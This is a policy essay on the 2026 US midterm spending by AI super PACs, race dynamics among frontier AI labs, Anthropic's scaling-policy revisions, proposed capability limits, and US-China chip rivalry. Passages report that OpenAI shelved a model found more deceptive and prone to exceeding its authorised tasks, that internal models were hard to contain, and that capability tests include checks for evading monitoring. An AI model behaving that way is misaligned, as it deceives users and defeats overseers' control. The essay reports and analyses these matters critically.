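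Fairshake's $166 million and the AI super PACs' $79 million add up to $245 million, and smaller crypto groups could account for the remainder. The $79 million comes from White's tracker, as reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two AI networks' own totals add up to far more, at least $117 million. Spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race, can explain part of the difference, and advertising by the nonprofits may explain some of the rest.

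AI money was still a minor part of election spending. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, according to a report carried by NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to all causes, mainly Republican ones. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future. If they hoped to influence AI policy, general support for the president's party may have been the better investment, since Trump can veto any bill.

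### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races, according to NDTV Profit. Two races were still undecided at the time.

These win rates mostly reflect which candidates the networks chose. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and 8 with an even chance would expect 42 winners even if its spending changed no votes. Measuring the effect of the money would require a comparison with similar candidates who received none, and neither network's record includes that comparison.

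A seat that is safe in November can still be contested in the primary. In March, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in Texas and North Carolina primaries, and all three won, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). After the New York primary, an account published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that 25 of the 28 primary candidates the group had backed had won, one had lost, and two were still awaiting their primaries. Money may matter more in primaries, because voters cannot choose by party and often know little about the candidates. But Kovacevich noted that AI groups mostly supported incumbents, who usually win anyway.

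Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, though the records did not yet show all the spending on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, the most the AI industry spent on any competitive general election. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". House candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost after the Republican arm spent more than $500,000 on each.

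Public First backed better-known winners, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, two state legislators who had written AI laws. Rutinel unseated a Republican incumbent. But several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

White reports that the side favoured by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and that $74.7 million went to the losing side. This total is weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because crypto groups spent more than $64 million of it on one race, trying unsuccessfully to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. The AI spending that White lists for the lost races adds up to only about $7 million.

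Winning candidates may also disagree with their donors. Leading the Future spent $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Public First also ran advertisements for him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries in the House, has called for "federal guardrails".

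### What voters said at the polls

Post-election polls seem to disagree wildly about how much AI mattered, because they asked different questions.

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, a total of 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports that 56% were influenced by "AI and data centers", while *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes the subject as "AI data centers". A voter worried about her electricity bill and one worried about human extinction could therefore have given the same answer. Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten named government corruption (CBS News, 2026).

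Few voters chose AI when asked for their top issue. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his post-election poll, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In June, Echelon Insights (2026) found that 1% of voters ranked AI first among their concerns and 4% ranked it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living.

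CNN's exit poll doesn't help on this point because AI doesn't appear to have been an option when voters were asked for their top issue. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported that 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, with health care, foreign policy and crime making up the other 15%, which leaves no share for AI.

Voters were not indifferent to AI, despite the low rankings. Buchanan also found that when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The same gap between opinion and salience existed before the election. Salience may be rising, though. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39.

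### A bad year for Republicans

Public First's Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans lost heavily almost everywhere, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Trump's approval rating was 38%, most voters said inflation had caused them hardship, and most opposed his decision to attack Iran. CBS News (2026) analyzed its exit polls and called the election a referendum on Trump.

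Most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or Public First lost in the closest races, according to a tally that Stan cites. If voters had been punishing opposition to AI rules in particular, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. The tally is small and the candidates differed in many other ways, but it fits a national swing against Republicans better than a reaction to candidates' positions on AI.

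Brown's two races also suggest that some of Fairshake's reputation may have come from a favourable year rather than its money. In 2024, a good year for Republicans, he lost after crypto groups spent $40 million for his opponent. In 2026 they spent more than $64 million to stop him, and he won. The comparison is imperfect because he had a different opponent the second time and campaigned hard against data centres.

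*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports the best evidence for a separate effect, an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres near them, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition still predicted Democratic voting after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. I treat this as suggestive because Trump had loudly supported data centres, and people already angry with him may have turned against them for that reason. Only 13% of respondents cited a general distrust of AI or its makers as a reason for their opposition, and more cited harm to the environment.

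### The bills nobody introduced

The threat of campaign spending could stop a legislator from writing a bill, and election results would not show it. If the threat works as Chamon and Kaplan describe, a legislator who fears becoming the next Bores drops the idea without a super PAC having to attack her, and no record of the threat exists. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, argues that Leading the Future's purpose was to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out". Her claim is plausible, but it is about what the network intended, not whether it succeeded.

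There is little evidence so far that legislators are broadly retreating from AI regulation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Fortune (2026) in June that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more state AI bills than in the previous year. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who defied the White House over his AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. Wiener and Rutinel will bring their experience of writing AI laws to Congress. But counting bills is a weak test, because a bill still counts if its sponsor quietly replaces a ban on dangerous releases with a reporting duty. A better test would compare how strict bills were before and after the super PACs appeared, in places where the PACs posed a greater threat and places where they posed a smaller one.

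Public First's money should also weaken the threat. In the model, A loses nothing if another group matches the money spent against her, and Bores received more than twice what Leading the Future spent to defeat him. But this protection depends on what Public First's donors want. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI, so neither might defend a politician who wants to halt development. Campaign money could then narrow the range of proposals even if the two networks' spending balances out in every race.

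Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear pro-AI spending. That may be true of a conspicuous vote while AI is in the news, but it is less likely to be true of the wording of an amendment, which few voters will see. Senate procedure also favours Leading the Future. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election when he noted that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network had just over $20 million left and said it would spend again in 2028.

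## Why do AI companies not slow down on their own?

Lobbying and campaign money help explain why governments have not made AI companies slow down, but not why the companies keep going when many of their own people want at least the option of slowing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Amodei could slow his own company without government help. The usual explanation for why companies seldom do so is a race dynamic, in which each competitor takes more risk than it would like because it expects the others to.

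### Two companies with the same choice

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they develop AI at the same pace, each gets 50. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 90 and the other gets 10. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, so each company that races lowers the expected payoff of both by 30.

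| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 50, B 50 | A −20, B 60 |
| A races | A 60, B −20 | A −10, B −10 |

Whatever company B does, company A ends up 10 better off by racing. B reasons the same way, so both race and lose 10 each, when each could have had 50 if neither had raced.

A company gains by racing if it counts only its own losses. It gains 40 in sales and takes on 30 of risk, but ignores the 30 it imposes on its rival and any risk it imposes on everyone else. If its own expected loss were 45, it would be better off not racing, whatever its rival did, and both companies would slow down without any agreement. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how dangerous executives believe their next model to be. Companies also release models every few months, rather than choosing once as the table assumes, so each could slow down on condition that the other did, provided it could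 see whether the other had.

### More companies and more information

Real races have more than two competitors, and precautions come in degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

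A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than watching a rival win, so the cut brings in εse/µ. It costs ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and its AI is now more dangerous. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

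s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en).

The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1 and e = 1. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% |
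| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the danger in this model, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. With two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 eliminates it.

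When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but two teams level with each other take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores with each new model, so they are probably closer to full knowledge of one another's capabilities.

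The percentages come from invented numbers, so only the direction in which they change is meaningful. The model also assumes one race with one winner, whose AI is the only one that can do harm. It leaves out courts, regulators, and any customers a team might gain by being careful. All the teams are equally hostile and never talk to each other, though Armstrong and colleagues note that teams might agree to take more precautions than competition alone would produce.

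### How the pressure reaches a company

A long pause would be expensive for an AI company that spends far more than it earns, because its payroll and data centre leases would continue while a rival took its customers. OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026, with a reported $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Investors who cover such a gap are paying for growth, which may have faltered. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

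Staff push companies both to keep up with rivals and to adopt responsible policies. A researcher who wants to work on the best models can move to whichever company has them, so a company that falls behind risks losing researchers. To spread good practice, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates mention the policy only to seem a good fit.

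Anthropic has tried to protect itself from investors. When it filed to list its shares on 26 October, it disclosed that a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board and that the trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) adds that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

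This arrangement makes it hard for shareholders to sack directors who slow the company down, but it doesn't reduce the pressure from rivals or the need for revenue. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, the company warned investors in the same filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

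Anthropic was the first company to publish rules for when it would stop, so its revisions are a good test of how such promises hold up. When it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up. The May 2025 version made this explicit in one case. Once a model needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" of any model as capable until that protection was in place.

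A footnote in the same version weakened the promise. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then admit how much risk AI posed and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research centre GovAI, reports that the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and that a later revision broadened it.

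On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and of the second list it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains these commitments about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
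| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
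| A careless rival is close behind | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

AI roughly counts as "highly capable" when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

A race produces the situation in the last row of the table. Anthropic's promise also resembles the leader's strategy in the race model, since the company commits to being careful for as long as it has a lead to give up.

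Anthropic's (2026) main argument for the rewrite was that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It added that a single company could not provide some of the safeguards that later models would need, including security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company also cited "heightened competition".

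That argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies it would leave behind. Without that assumption, the race model suggests that leaving would reduce the risk. If one of three ignorant teams drops out at µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, because the remaining two have less reason to cut corners. Anthropic may well be more careful than some of its rivals, but every company in a race can believe this about itself.

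Williams and Freund disliked the change to Anthropic's policy at first but later came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. The old rules also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards. The new policy does not lower any existing protection, and it requires regular public reports on risk, including from unreleased models that are more dangerous than the public ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher and describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

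The more important change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if it leads or if rivals tighten theirs. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and would have had to publicly invoke a footnote to relax them. The board had to approve the change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust, which is supposed to resist commercial pressure, either agreed with it or failed to stop it.

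### When companies have held back

Companies do sometimes give up time and money for safety, which a strict reading of the payoff table would not predict. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. Pachocki had just written that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

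OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is a counterexample, but a limited one. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and much of the damage would have fallen on OpenAI, which was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face hack. In the table's terms, OpenAI's own expected loss was probably larger than what it stood to gain. A company has less reason to hold back a model that sells well and puts most of its risk on other people.

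Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic's products kept coming out on time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy that day for unrelated reasons. Investors at least did not treat a six-week delay as a serious setback.

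### Doubts inside the companies

Holding back a release does not necessarily slow the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

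OpenAI is also in a dispute with former staff, much like Google's with Timnit Gebru. On 9 October it announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

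Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, since the information is confidential. A company may have good reasons to control what it shares, even with an evaluator. But whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, and outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

### A limit for every company

If each company races because it expects the others to, an agreement among them is the obvious remedy. In late November Pachocki published OpenAI's record on a measure called perplexity and proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on it and other measurements, each promising not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed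 limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The payoff table shows why these details matter. Racing gives a company 10 more than slowing, so any penalty above 10 would make both companies slow down. But if companies can evade the rules and an inspector catches only one violation in four, the penalty has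 to exceed 40.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. In pretraining, the model learns to guess the next word of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. For example, if a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

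*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply to OpenAI's proposal for an AI speed limit by Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

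Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. But OpenAI has a reason for its choice, because models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this point.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight models of equal perplexity, ability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect, so the objection is to using perplexity as the only limit.

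Kaplan would combine several checks: tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations the way California's SB 53 does, those models fall below the size at which the law starts to apply, so lawmakers have a measurement problem too.

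*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In the race model, this kind of knowledge increases the danger. An agreement needs evidence about precautions as well as ability, and auditors could collect both without showing one company's results to another.

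Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products could look like one. Safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as protecting the public from dangerous buildings. Pachocki's suggestion that each company adopt the limits individually lowers the legal risk, but a company can drop a promise that binds only itself, as Anthropic did in February.

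Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, which OpenAI has lobbied for. It would need narrow wording, because companies could use meetings about how fast to improve their models to protect prices or shut out a newcomer. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem by having Congress require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. The companies would not need an agreement among themselves, but the bill would have to pass every veto point that has stopped other bills.

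## How does rivalry with China affect the case for restraint?

A US law could make OpenAI and Anthropic both slow down, but it would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba in China. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who helps fund Leading the Future, has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Dario Amodei worries far more than Andreessen about losing control of AI, but he has also warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first.

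### The argument at its strongest

Two rival states face much the same choice as the two companies in the payoff table, but with higher stakes and no court to enforce a deal. Suppose a country that hurries has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and a careful one has a 2% chance. If the United States and China both hurry, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If only the United States takes care, the chance falls to about 12%. Americans would still face most of the original risk, and China would gain the stronger economy and army. If both take care, the chance falls to about 4%, but the United States cannot achieve that alone.

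Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could be the safer course, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its AI safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find several gaps in this plan. China might attack before it fell too far behind. An American monopoly on advanced AI could also help a dictator at home. And the Trump administration, which would have to use the lead for safety, has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent AI would do what people want.

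The case against slowing down unilaterally also depends on the factual assumptions that China is racing for the same goal, that the American lead is too small to allow a slowdown, and that neither side could check whether the other was keeping an agreement.

### What China is aiming for

China's government does not appear to be trying to build superhuman AI before anyone else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has also not pooled the country's computing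 power, which an all-out national effort would require.

China is also doing more about AI safety than people who call it a reckless rival suggest. It requires security assessments for chatbots and has been preparing a general AI law since mid-2023. In 2025 it backed a new association as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Premier Li Qiang published a plan for global AI governance. In The Wire China that year, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke described these steps as a sign of a strong appetite for cooperation. But none of these steps limits how capable Chinese companies' models may be, and a government can make such statements without committing itself to much.

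Public plans are also weak evidence about secret ones, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. A larger problem for the critics is that the argument for racing can hold even if China isn't racing. If Chinese companies kept improving their models for commercial reasons, they would eventually overtake the United States if it stopped.

### How much delay a lead can cover

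Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. That comparison uses released models, and American companies also have much stronger unreleased ones, so their real lead may be longer.

A seven-month lead would allow some restraint. If each wait between models that Amodei proposes shortened the lead by the full 90 days and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the lead would run out during the third wait. In practice Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American work. Two legal scholars who criticize the race metaphor in Lawfare describe AI knowledge as "leaky".

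US officials are often confident about the American lead over China when they are not discussing safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in making its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He had an interest in presenting American policy as a success, and a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in models. But if he is roughly right, a delay of a few months would not end the US lead, though a halt of several years might.

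### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both an AI race and the language of racing could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between states more likely. People who believe they are in a race think caution will make them lose, and their rivals respond to what they say.

The Cold War offers a precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead, but by then it was already building far more missiles, and the Soviet Union went on to build up its own.

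In a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That seems a little too strong, since American alarm began after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. But American companies did use the story. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch.

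Companies have since used the argument against many kinds of rules. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the White House on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright law. The AI Now Institute finds the same argument in fights over antitrust and data privacy.

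There is less evidence that such talk has changed what China does. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said there that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is the effect Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh feared, but it is one person's account.

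### Chip exports as a test

A government that believed it was in a race for a decisive weapon would try hard to keep the necessary equipment from its rival. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs. US policy on selling them to China has changed direction several times.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China |
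| January 2025 | It published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world, though no one ever enforced it |
| Summer 2025 | The Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market |
| December 2025 | Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department began to judge H200 sales case by case, instead of presuming refusal |
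| November 2026 | It required licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to large numbers of advanced chips |

The January rule capped a company's shipments to China at half of what it sold to American customers and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to be allowed to sell, arguing that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. He and Trump brokered the H200 arrangement, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, then pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports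 to China*.

Lobbying is only part of the explanation, since some officials wanted to keep China dependent on American chips anyway. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought winning meant getting the whole world to run on American technology. Several of Trump's advisers also doubted that AGI was near. Selling chips makes sense given those beliefs. A few months' delay could be disastrous in a race where the first country to build superintelligence wins for good, but it matters much less in a decades-long race over whose chips and software the world buys. The administration has used the urgency of the first race to resist safety rules, but has set chip policy as if it were in the second.

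The reversal in November 2026 came during a scandal. Huang resigned over his ties to the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres, which covers any that offer Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H200 chips. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. Its licensed sales to China had reached $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. US rules still allow licensed H200 sales, so for now Nvidia's halt goes further than the government requires.

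Before Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, Beijing was already withholding permission for large-scale imports, which left about 600,000 of them waiting in Hong Kong, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A government racing to build AGI first would probably have taken them. Beijing seems to care more about ending its dependence on American suppliers, which suggests patience rather than a lack of ambition.

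### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Security arguments can also work against limits that a company sets for itself. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that barred the military from using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks broke down in February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

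Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government's measures were "illegal and baseless" retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little sense if he thought the company might sabotage it (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

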